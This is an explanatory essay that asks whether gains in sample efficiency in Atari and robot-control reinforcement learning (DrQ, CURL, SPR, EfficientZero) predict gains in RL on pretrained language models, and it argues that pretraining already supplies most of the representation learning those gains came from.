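# Pretrained priors and learning from scratch: does sample-efficiency progress in game RL predict progress in language-model RL?

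## Two starting points for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring its actions with a reward signal. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which in modern work is a neural network. The training algorithm uses the scores, rather than examples of correct actions, to adjust the network's weights so that actions that scored well become more likely.

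During the 2010s, researchers developed reinforcement learning (RL) methods mostly on video games and simulated robots, using networks that started from random weights. AI companies now apply RL to language models that have already trained on a huge body of text. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers greatly reduced the amount of play a game agent needs, and some forecasters use that record to estimate how quickly RL on language models will improve. The reliability of those estimates depends on how closely the two kinds of training resemble each other.

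### An Atari agent with random weights

DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games, training from scratch on each one. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) describes the set-up that became standard. An emulator produces 60 frames per second of play, each 210 by 160 pixels, with no labels for objects such as balls or walls. Researchers usually shrink the frames to 84 by 84 and remove the colour. They then feed the network several consecutive frames at once, because a single frame can omit vital information. In Space Invaders, for example, enemy projectiles are sometimes invisible for several frames. The agent responds with one of up to 18 joystick inputs, and its reward comes from changes in the game's score.

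DQN learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward that a situation should lead to. For a game state s and a joystick input a, the network outputs a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the reward that will follow from pressing a now and playing well afterwards. The policy is to press whichever input has the highest Q, apart from occasional random presses that expose the agent to moves it would otherwise never try. At the start every Q is noise. The agent stores what happened after each action, and training repeatedly draws old experiences from the store and moves Q(s, a) towards a slightly better-informed target:

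target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the possible next inputs a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant reward count for less. If breaking a brick earns points, the estimate rises first for the moment just before the hit, then for earlier moments, back to the move that set up the shot. The same corrections also have to build the network's representation, the internal features it computes from raw pixels, because DQN has no other source for them.

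A sample here is one transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Dorner counts samples in frames. DQN holds each action for four frames, so its frame count is four times its decision count. Its 200 million frames per game equal about 38 days of non-stop play. To compare results across games, researchers use a human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and the average of professional human testers at 100%. Those testers had practised each game for about two hours.

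### A language model with a pretrained start

Training a language model starts with pretraining, which teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text and produces a base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes RL as the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

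Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran this second stage on mathematics in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. At each step, a model with 8 billion weights wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Each answer could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called a rollout. In the simplest version, a program checks the final answer and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

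Their starting algorithm closely resembles GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly and needs no table or network of value estimates. It raises the probability of the tokens in good rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones. To decide what counts as good, it compares each answer with the average for the same problem. The advantage of answer i in a group of 16 is

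A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If the model gets 4 of the 16 right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of every token in a correct answer, and pushes down the probability of tokens in a wrong answer a third as strongly. If the model gets 12 right, the sizes swap, so each wrong answer affects the weights more than each correct one. The copy of the model that writes the answers lags slightly behind the copy being trained, so the algorithm also weights each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies. It clips this ratio to keep any single update from going too far.

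If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A network with random weights would output random tokens and practically never reach a correct answer, so it would learn nothing from practically all of its groups. GRPO works on hard mathematics because the base model already gets some of the problems right some of the time.

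### What counts as a sample

An Atari sample is one transition, while a language-model sample is usually a whole rollout, which contains thousands of token choices. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In a May 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Josh You worked out the size of the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model: 90 steps, with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. That makes 46,080 rollouts, over 4,000 times fewer than DQN's frames for a single game. At a rough 10,000 tokens per answer, however, it also makes some 460 million tokens, more than twice DQN's frames. (The rollout count flatters RL in any case, since Microsoft had first trained the model on written-out reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini.)

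An Atari score can change at any moment of play, whereas a language model may write thousands of tokens of mathematics and be graded only once, at the end. Atari frames also take very little compute to generate, since one emulator can produce more than 6,000 a second, as Dorner notes. In language-model RL, a large model must write a long answer for each rollout, so generating samples accounts for much of the compute.

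Comparing the absolute sample efficiency of DQN and a language model therefore makes little sense. Rates of improvement are easier to compare because they are ratios, which don't depend on the choice of unit. But each rate must be measured in a fixed unit, since a method that halves the number of rollouts while doubling their length saves little data.

### The record in games

Dorner defines the sample efficiency of an algorithm, for a given task and a given score, as

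sample efficiency = 1 / S

where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task. Fixing the score and counting samples avoids an awkward question about whether twice the score in a game means twice the skill. An agent that needs half as many frames to reach the same level is twice as efficient, whatever the game.

Dorner searched systematically for papers on each benchmark and used their published training curves (plots of score against samples) instead of running agents. Dorner read off each curve how many samples the algorithm needed to first reach the chosen score, then fitted an exponential to the best efficiency achieved up to each publication date. The slope gives a doubling time.

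| Setting | Tasks | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Same rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, from pixels | Median human-normalised score over 57 games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| Simulated control, from simulator state | Five walking, running and hopping bodies | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 5.3 times |
| Simulated control, from pixels | Four tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup | about 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 8 times |

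In the middle row, the network receives the simulator's description of the body, such as positions and speeds. In the bottom row, it receives only images. Many of the record-setting agents in that row used extra training objectives or altered copies of the images to learn a representation faster.

These doubling times are uncertain. They can vary widely within a single task. For a simulated one-legged hopper, efficiency doubled every 24 months at a low score and every 8 months at a higher one. Some estimates also depend heavily on the fitting method. For matching the performance of C51, an Atari agent from 2017, the main fit gives a doubling time of 18 months, but two alternatives give 1.2 and 42.6 months, because the record at that level had changed only once in three years. The pixel-control benchmark dates from 2018 and Dorner's data end in August 2020, so the fastest trend also has the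 shortest history. That trend cannot continue for long, because extending it naively would have an agent learning to walk from one sample within six and a half years.

Published curves can also distort the trend in sample efficiency. Researchers who care mainly about the final score have little reason to tune for efficiency, so if later researchers cared more about it, part of the trend reflects a change of aim. In one example from Dorner, researchers made Rainbow, an existing Atari agent, more than ten times as sample-efficient in the low-data range, largely by retuning it to update the network more often for each new sample. This uses more compute to save samples, which is worthwhile when samples are scarce but matters less to a forecaster concerned with compute.

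Still, efficiency improved in all three settings, mostly by a factor of 1.5 to several per year, so the basic finding does not depend on any one curve.

### Why forecasters want a guide

Atari scores rose only partly because agents learned more efficiently. By Dorner's count, roughly half of the progress in top scores came from using more samples, as the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion in about five years.

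RL on language models also began with a rapid increase in scale. OpenAI's o3, which learned through RL to reason at length before answering, used ten times the training compute of o1, from four months earlier, and that figure almost certainly refers to the RL stage. The gains were large, as a comparison with the older GPT-4o in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows. The two models had about the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text), but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from RL. Anthropic's models showed a smaller gain at similar pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

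In a May 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You argued that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. The RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a model comparable to o1, had taken about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP), or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain it. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Tenfold growth every few months would close a gap of that size "perhaps within a year", and after that RL compute could grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning models might then slow too, or it might stay fast if it had come mostly from better data and algorithms.

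The starting point was uncertain. For R1-Zero, a model related to R1, Khatri and colleagues put RL compute at 3.75% of pretraining compute, about a fifth of You's estimate. But if RL compute grows tenfold every four months, a fivefold error changes the date it reaches the ceiling by only about three months.

The labs kept scaling RL. Khatri and colleagues report a jump in RL compute between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 similar to o3's. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling post-training (everything after pretraining) on a smaller model. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains were coming from more RL compute. At the coding company Cursor, 85% of the compute behind its 2026 model Composer 2.5 went into further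 training and RL on top of another developer's open base model. That figure combines RL with other training, but it leaves little room for RL's share to grow another tenfold.

There are also signs that the tenfold pace has ended. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, relays a clarification that this total includes RL. If RL runs had started at the size of R1's in January 2025 and grown tenfold every four months, they would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by autumn 2025. However, some of the 2026 Claude models may have used more than that, and Anthropic is only one company. Labs usually keep training compute secret, and there seems to be no public figure for RL's share of it at any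 leading lab in late 2026. Total compute budgets, which limit RL, are growing more slowly than RL compute once did. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that spending on all compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Capabilities kept rising. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly concludes that the compute efficiency of RL has probably improved substantially since o1 and o3, though the public data are thin. Better base models also contributed to the year's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026)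 found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. With compute growing a few-fold a year, the efficiency of RL matters more to a forecast than it did in 2025. Nobody outside the labs has a long series of efficiency measurements for language-model RL, but there is one for games.

Researchers doubled the sample efficiency of game agents every year or so, and some forecasters infer from this that RL on language models will improve at a comparable rate. Critics reply that much of the gain in games came from teaching a randomly initialised network to represent its inputs, a skill that a pretrained language model already has.

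## Self-supervised learning, data augmentation and auxiliary losses in game agents

DQN had to learn to interpret the screen and play the game at the same time, with only the score as a training signal. From 2019 on, researchers got agents to learn far more from each frame, partly by training the network on targets other than reward.

Researchers compared the methods on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames of each game. That is just under two hours of play, and DQN had 500 times as many frames.

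### Why the score trains a vision network slowly

In most Atari games, the player scores nothing at most steps, so the reward is zero. An agent that has only seen zeros can meet all its targets by predicting zero, whatever the screen shows. *EfficientZero*, an explanatory essay, points out that agents trained this way cannot start to learn until they receive rewards that vary. Even then, a reward is one number per step. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, contrast this single number with the network's internal description of a screen, which contains at least a few hundred numbers.

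When the reward is zero, DQN's target depends entirely on the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Early in training this estimate is noise, so the gradients that reach the vision layers have little to do with what is on the screen. The estimate improves later, but it shifts whenever the weights change, and the true value also shifts as the agent plays better.

A network that sees few frames can also memorise them. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for simulated robots, on images. They tried vision networks with between 220,000 and 2.4 million weights, and agents with larger networks did worse. An agent trained on little data collects only 10,000 to 100,000 transitions, from a few hundred episodes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A large network can memorise a value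 for each frame without learning what the values depend on. Small networks memorise less but represent the screen poorly.

SAC learns much more slowly from images than from the simulator's own description of the robot's body. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) reports that on a walking task with a top score of about 1,000, SAC reached 948 from the description after 500,000 steps, but only 42 from images. A few consecutive frames contain most of the same information about the body, so most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of extracting it.

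An agent needs three kinds of knowledge that the score conveys only faintly:

- *Perception* is knowing what the screen shows, such as where the ball is and which enemies are left.
- *Dynamics* is knowing how the game moves, including what each joystick input does.
- *Invariance* is knowing which inputs count as the same, for instance that a slightly shifted picture calls for the same move.

Researchers can supply invariance directly through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of an input that the agent should treat alike. They can also use self-supervised learning, which makes training targets out of the data itself, without rewards or labels (predicting the next token of a text is another example). In game agents this usually takes the form of an auxiliary loss, an extra objective added to the reward objective:

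L_total = L_RL + λ · L_auxiliary

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. Gradients from both losses update the same vision layers, so the value estimates can use features learned partly from the auxiliary loss.

In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) sort the many self-supervised losses by what the network must do: match two versions of an image, recognise how an image was altered, reconstruct an image, or fill in a missing part of a transition. Reconstruction mostly trains perception, while predicting the next state from the current state and action trains the network to model dynamics. Matching trains invariance, though it can also require a good deal of perception.

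### Shifted images

DrQ (data-regularised Q), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, builds in the fact that shifting the whole image by a few pixels does not change what the agent should do. Whenever training draws an 84-by-84 image from the store of past experience, the program pads it with a four-pixel border copied from the edge pixels, then cuts out an 84-by-84 window at random. This shifts the scene by up to four pixels in each direction. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows, so one stored image yields 81 different inputs.

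The underlying assumption is that

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

where f shifts the state s by a random amount ν. An untrained network violates this equation and gives different values to different shifts of one scene. DrQ makes use of the disagreement. It averages the network's estimates over K shifted copies of the next state to get a steadier target:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ)

Here a′ₖ is the action that the policy chooses for copy k. Training then pulls the estimates for M shifted copies of the current state towards that one target, by minimising

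(1/M) Σₘ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)²

Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling towards the paddle, no brick has just broken, so the reward is 0, and γ is 0.99. The network values the next state at 5 under one shift and at 7 under another. With a single shifted copy, the target would be 4.95 or 6.93, depending on which shift was sampled. Averaging the two gives 5.94. The second formula then moves the network's value for every sampled shift of the current screen towards 5.94, which a network that has only memorised exact pixel positions cannot produce for all of them.

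Kostrikov and colleagues used two copies in each average for simulated robots. Their Atari agent used one copy, so it did no averaging, but its images were still shifted and given small random changes in brightness. On the robot tasks, shifts alone closed most of the performance gap between large and small vision networks. Shifts also helped the agent learn more from stored experience. Replacing one large update per step with four smaller ones made the DrQ agent learn faster, whereas an agent trained on unaltered images overfit more on some tasks.

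With DrQ, the researcher builds in the knowledge that the exact position of the picture is irrelevant, which an agent trained on reward alone would have to infer from many scored examples. DrQ adds no information about what the objects are or how they move. The researcher also has to choose the alteration carefully, because mirroring a Breakout screen from left to right, for example, reverses the correct joystick move. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried flips, small rotations, brightness changes and blanked-out squares, but shifts worked best on the robot tasks. According to *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), this kind of augmentation had already become an essential part of several RL algorithms that learn from images.

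### Telling one moment from another

CURL (contrastive unsupervised representations for reinforcement learning) turns altered images into a matching exercise. The program draws a batch of stored observations and takes two random crops of each. In the robot tasks, these are 84-by-84 windows cut from a 100-by-100 image. One network encodes the first crop as a vector q, the query. A second network encodes the other crops as vectors called keys. Training adjusts the first network so that each query resembles the key from its own observation, k₊, more than it resembles the keys from the rest of the batch. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

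L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / ( exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ) ]

The sum runs over the keys from other observations. W is a learned matrix, and the number qᵀWk measures how similar a query and a key are. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the network assigns to the right match.

On Atari, a batch holds 32 observations. A network that cannot tell them apart gives the right match a probability of 1/32, for a loss of ln 32, or about 3.5. If the probability rises to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1. To reach 90%, the network has to detect what distinguishes one moment from another regardless of the crop, such as which bricks are gone and where the ball is. Each batch supplies 32 of these matching problems with known answers, even before the agent has scored a point.

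The network that encodes the keys is a slow-moving copy of the one that encodes the queries. After each update, its weights θ_k move a small part of the way towards the query network's weights θ_q:

θ_k ← m · θ_k + (1 − m) · θ_q

With m at 0.95, for example, they move 5% of the way. This keeps the keys fairly stable while the query network learns.

CURL mainly trains perception, along with invariance to cropping. Reward alone trains both poorly, because two very different screens can have the same value, and an agent that only estimates values can treat them as one. The matching exercise trains the agent to tell them apart. On many of the robot tasks, Srinivas and colleagues got a nearly optimal policy even when they trained the image-processing layers only on matching, not on reward. The main exception was a running robot.

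CURL captures less about dynamics. Each observation is a stack of three or four consecutive frames, so it shows speed and direction. Matching whole stacks worked better than matching single frames on most robot tasks, particularly those that need balance or coordination. But CURL never predicts the result of an action, and it treats two neighbouring observations as different even when they show almost the same situation. Researchers also dispute whether matching adds anything beyond the crops themselves. Li and colleagues found that losses like CURL's brought no meaningful improvement over well-chosen augmentation.

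### Predicting what comes next

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, trained an agent to predict its own future features. Their method, SPR, works as follows:

1. The vision network encodes the current screen as a block of 3,136 numbers, z_t.
2. A small transition network, h, takes z_t and the action that the agent actually took, and predicts the features of the next screen: ẑ_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t). The prediction goes back into h with the next action, and so on for five steps.
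3. A target network encodes the five screens that really followed.
4. Further layers turn the predicted and the real features into shorter vectors, ŷ and ỹ, and the loss compares their directions.

L_SPR = − Σ_{k=1…5} (ŷ_{t+k} · ỹ_{t+k}) / (‖ŷ_{t+k}‖ ‖ỹ_{t+k}‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between a predicted vector and a real one. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so five perfect predictions give a loss of −5. Schwarzer and colleagues added this loss, with a weight λ of 2, to the loss of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

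Five steps are 20 frames, or a third of a second. Suppose the ball in Pong is approaching while the agent holds the joystick up. To predict the features that far ahead, the network must encode the ball's speed and direction as well as its position. It must also distinguish the paddle, which the joystick moves, from the ball, which the joystick affects only when the paddle hits it. Probably nobody scores in that time, so the rewards are all zero, but SPR still has five vector targets to train on.

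The loss has a useless solution. If the vision network turned every screen into the same vector, every prediction would be perfect. SPR therefore blocks corrections from reaching the target network. Its weights simply follow those of the main network:

θ_target ← τ · θ_target + (1 − τ) · θ_main

With τ at 0.99, the target network moves 1% of the way toward the main network at each update, so the prediction targets barely change. Schwarzer and colleagues used this setting for unaltered images. When they also shifted the images and varied their brightness, τ = 0 worked best. This setting makes the target network an exact copy of the main one, so the only remaining safeguard against collapse is that gradients don't flow through the target network. They suspect that the reward objective also helps prevent collapse, since it trains the vision network too.

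SPR mainly learns dynamics. It also trains perception, because the features must include whatever makes the next screen predictable. Augmentation adds invariance, because the program alters each screen in the sequence independently and the prediction must still hold. SPR also avoids the computation needed to predict pixels. SimPLe, an earlier agent, learned to generate future video frames of the game and then practised in that simulation, but training took several weeks.

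### A model good enough to plan with

EfficientZero applies nearly the same loss to an agent that looks ahead before it moves. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns its own model of each game. In MuZero, a network H encodes a screen o_t as an internal state s_t, and a network G predicts the state that would follow a given action. Other networks estimate the reward, the value of a state and which moves look promising. Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to run Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted futures and explores mostly the better branches.

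MuZero trains all of its networks on reward, value and the moves that the search prefers. It plays very well after enormous amounts of play, but poorly after two hours. One reason is that nothing forces an imagined state to agree with the state that H computes when the real screen arrives. Ye and colleagues added a consistency loss to bring the two together:

L_consistency = − Σ_{k=1…5} cos( P₂(P₁(ŝ_{t+k})), P₁(s_{t+k}) )

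Here ŝ_{t+k} is the state that G predicts after k actions, s_{t+k} = H(o_{t+k}) is the state computed from the real screen, and P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks. Gradients pass only through the predicted state, which again blocks the easiest way for the representations to collapse. The form of the loss comes from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels.

Ye and colleagues tested what the consistency loss changes by training a separate network to redraw the screen from the agent's internal states. The network redrew the current screen well whether or not the agent had trained with the loss. From states the agent predicted one to five steps ahead, it produced recognisable screens only if the agent had trained with the loss. Without the loss, the predicted states drifted away from the kind that real screens produce. In Breakout, an agent trained without it would be choosing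 between left and right using predictions that no longer showed where the ball was.

EfficientZero's consistency loss extracts the same information as SPR, mainly dynamics, and also uses augmented images to add some invariance. When Rainbow with SPR acts, it uses the improved features but not the transition network, whereas EfficientZero searches with the model that the loss has trained.

Ye and colleagues also changed how the agent plans and how it estimates value. For planning, EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, Σ γⁱ r_{t+i}, instead of the reward at each step, because the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, for example, a viewer can tell that an idle paddle will miss the ball long before they can tell in which frame the point will be lost. The change to value estimates corrects for old experience, which was collected when the agent played worse.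 The older an episode is, the fewer of its recorded rewards go into the value target, and a fresh search with the current networks estimates the rest of the return.

It isn't fully clear why the consistency loss works so well. The essay *EfficientZero* describes its success as puzzling, since the targets start out as the features of a random network, and learning to predict them could waste capacity on irrelevant detail. Atari may be an easy case, because much of what moves on the screen affects the score. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) similarly expect self-supervised losses to speed up learning when data are scarce, provided that the losses are consistent with the task.

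### Scores on Atari 100k

The usual summary figure is the median human-normalised score over the 26 games.

| Published | Agent | Main addition | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SimPLe | Practice inside a learned video model of the game | 14.4% |
| April 2020 | CURL | Matching two crops of one observation | 17.5% |
| April 2020 | DrQ | Shifted images | 26.8% |
| July 2020 | SPR | Prediction of future features | 41.5% |
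| November 2021 | EfficientZero | Consistency loss on a model used for planning | 116.0% |

The list gives published scores in chronological order, and neighbouring rows differ in more than the method named. CURL did not set a record, since a retuned version of Rainbow had already reached 20.4%. Ye and colleagues report 116.0% for EfficientZero in their discussion of the results but 109.0% in their abstract and table. Both figures are far above SPR's, the previous best.

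Small differences in this table mean little. An earlier version of CURL scored a median of 24.8% from three runs per game. When Srinivas and colleagues switched to a different code base and made 20 runs per game, the median dropped to 17.5%. Those 20 runs ended with scores from 255 to 2,869 in Frostbite. Schwarzer and colleagues say that a handful of games usually determines the median, and call it an unreliable measure of overall performance.

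Such noise is too small to explain the jump to EfficientZero. DQN's median on the same 26 games was 95.9% after 200 million frames, and EfficientZero passed it with one five-hundredth of the data. That is about nine doublings of sample efficiency in under seven years, or one every nine months. Dorner's estimate for Atari up to 2020 was slightly slower, at one doubling every 10 to 18 months. The comparison somewhat overstates the trend, because Atari 100k leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent struggles to find the first reward.

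In 2023, an agent called BBF also passed human level, with a larger network, many more updates per step and SPR's loss. *Bigger, Better, Faster* reports BBF's score as an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, so it does not belong in the median column. BBF used no search when choosing actions and much less computing hardware than EfficientZero.

By these measures, agents had matched people who had also played each game for two hours. But unlike the agents, the people had been looking at moving objects all their lives, and many had presumably played other games.

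## The case that pretraining has already supplied most of the gain

The human players' head start suggests an objection to forecasts based on the game record. The argument runs as follows:

1. Game agents needed so many samples mainly because they started from random weights and had to learn to represent the screen while they learned to play.
2. They became more sample-efficient mainly because researchers found faster ways to learn those representations.
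3. A language model has already learned good representations before RL begins.
4. RL on language models therefore can't collect the same gain again, and its sample efficiency should improve more slowly than the game record suggests.

The conclusion is only about the rate of improvement, so someone who accepts it can also think that RL on language models is already very sample-efficient, because pretraining supplied in one step the gains that took game researchers years.

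### Priors before algorithms

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a broad version of this case in *The Second Half* (2025). Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning whatever the agent knows before training starts. For decades researchers worked mostly on the algorithm, and nearly all their agents started from scratch. OpenAI then put much of its effort into environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of games and other tasks, and tried to turn ordinary computer use into a game through a project called Universe. Its agents mastered the video game Dota and learned to control a robotic hand, but they never came close to browsing the web, and what they learned in one domain did not transfer to others. Yao concludes that they lacked language pretraining. The "RL algorithm might be the most trivial part", Yao writes, once a model has that pretraining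 and can reason in words before it acts.

Yao also describes a case where pretraining was not enough. CALM, an agent Yao built on the early language model GPT-2 to play text adventure games, needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and the skill didn't transfer to new ones. Yao gives two reasons. The games were unlike most internet text, and the agent could only issue commands such as opening a chest. It couldn't first work out that a dungeon is dangerous, that it needs a weapon, and that the weapon may be in a locked chest.

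A model pretrained on a vast amount of human reasoning tends to produce useful thoughts rather than random ones. Without that pretraining, letting an agent think should make learning harder, because thoughts are extra actions that leave the world unchanged, and there is no limit to their number. Yao compares them to empty boxes. If one of two boxes holds $1 million, a random pick earns $500,000 on average, but if endless empty boxes are added, the average falls to zero. Yao admits to having no full explanation of why thinking works so well for pretrained models.

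A prior in Yao's sense therefore includes both representations and a tendency to try sensible things. That tendency matters a great deal when the only feedback is a reward at the end.

### What a pass-or-fail reward can teach

Information theory gives a way to measure how much such a reward can teach. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

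H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per rollout. The table shows how this quantity depends on the pass rate. The last column applies to GRPO with 16 answers per problem, which learns nothing from a group unless it contains both right and wrong answers.

| Pass rate p | Bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | about 5,500 | 0.016% |
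| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | nearly 100% |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits of information because it is so unlikely, but it comes only about once in a thousand attempts. Each failure is expected and carries about 0.0014 bits.

A network with random weights starts at the top of the table or far above it. If the right answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the network finds it on average once in 100,000 tries. For a three-token answer, the odds are one in 10¹⁵. Next-token training works much better here because it shows the network the right token instead of waiting for the network to guess it. One single-token example carries log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, which is about 90,000 times as much information as one RL attempt provides.

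Suppose pretraining raises the pass rate on a set of problems from 0.1% to 50%. The pass/fail result of each rollout can then give the model 88 times as much information on average, up from 0.011 bits to 1 bit, with no change to the RL algorithm. Developers also use mid-training, a further round of next-token training on chosen data, to raise the pass rate on tasks that ordinary web text covers poorly, such as long jobs with software tools. Above 50%, the information per rollout falls as the pass rate rises, reaching 0.08 bits at 99%, so a better base model helps only if the developers also find harder problems.

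In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in RL. Ord estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. As a rough check, GPT-4's weights could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive at most one bit of reward, or at most 0.0001 bits per token. On a long software task, it may write a million tokens before receiving that bit.

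These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn. Ord notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that bits differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord concludes that RL will produce deep skill in the tasks that labs train on and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. The calculation also helps explain why game agents were so slow to learn to see from reward alone, though an Atari score carries more than one bit per game.

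### Why so few bits go so far

RL can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, even though these numbers imply that RL should hardly work on language models either. One explanation is that RL needs to change very little, because the model can already do nearly everything the task requires.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) supports this answer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. On mathematics problems, RL worked as well with the smallest standard version, which has about 3 million trainable weights, as it did when training all 8 billion weights of the full model. The rewards carry less information than even those 3 million weights can store. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, so a run with about 10,000 problems and 32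 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which supply at most 5.3 million bits. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies 5.3 million bits in under 2 million tokens, or about a dozen novels.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which fixed random matrices translated into changes throughout a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions instead raised accuracy to only 83%.

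The jump from 76% probably overstates what the model learned. In a second experiment in the paper, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, a baseline the researchers took from another team, and training 13 parameters raises it to 91.8%. Harder tests give a better idea of the effect. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full training, which reached 55.2%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suspect that the knowledge was already in the model and that RL mostly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. They also found that larger models need smaller updates, as one would expect if a stronger prior leaves less for RL to do.

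They explain the advantage over imitation by the kind of information each method provides. A written solution contains the steps that matter along with the author's phrasing, layout and digressions, and imitation trains the model on all of it equally. RL gives the model many attempts at the same problem and marks which ones succeeded. Each reward carries little information, but all of it concerns the task, because features that contribute to success recur in the rewarded attempts while the rest cancel out.

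A game agent that starts from random weights has to learn everything through RL, from the outline of a ball to the timing of a shot, and the reward signal carries very little information. A language model has already learned most of what it needs from next-token training, and RL makes a small, precise change to it. This difference may explain why several techniques that were central to game RL have done little for language models.

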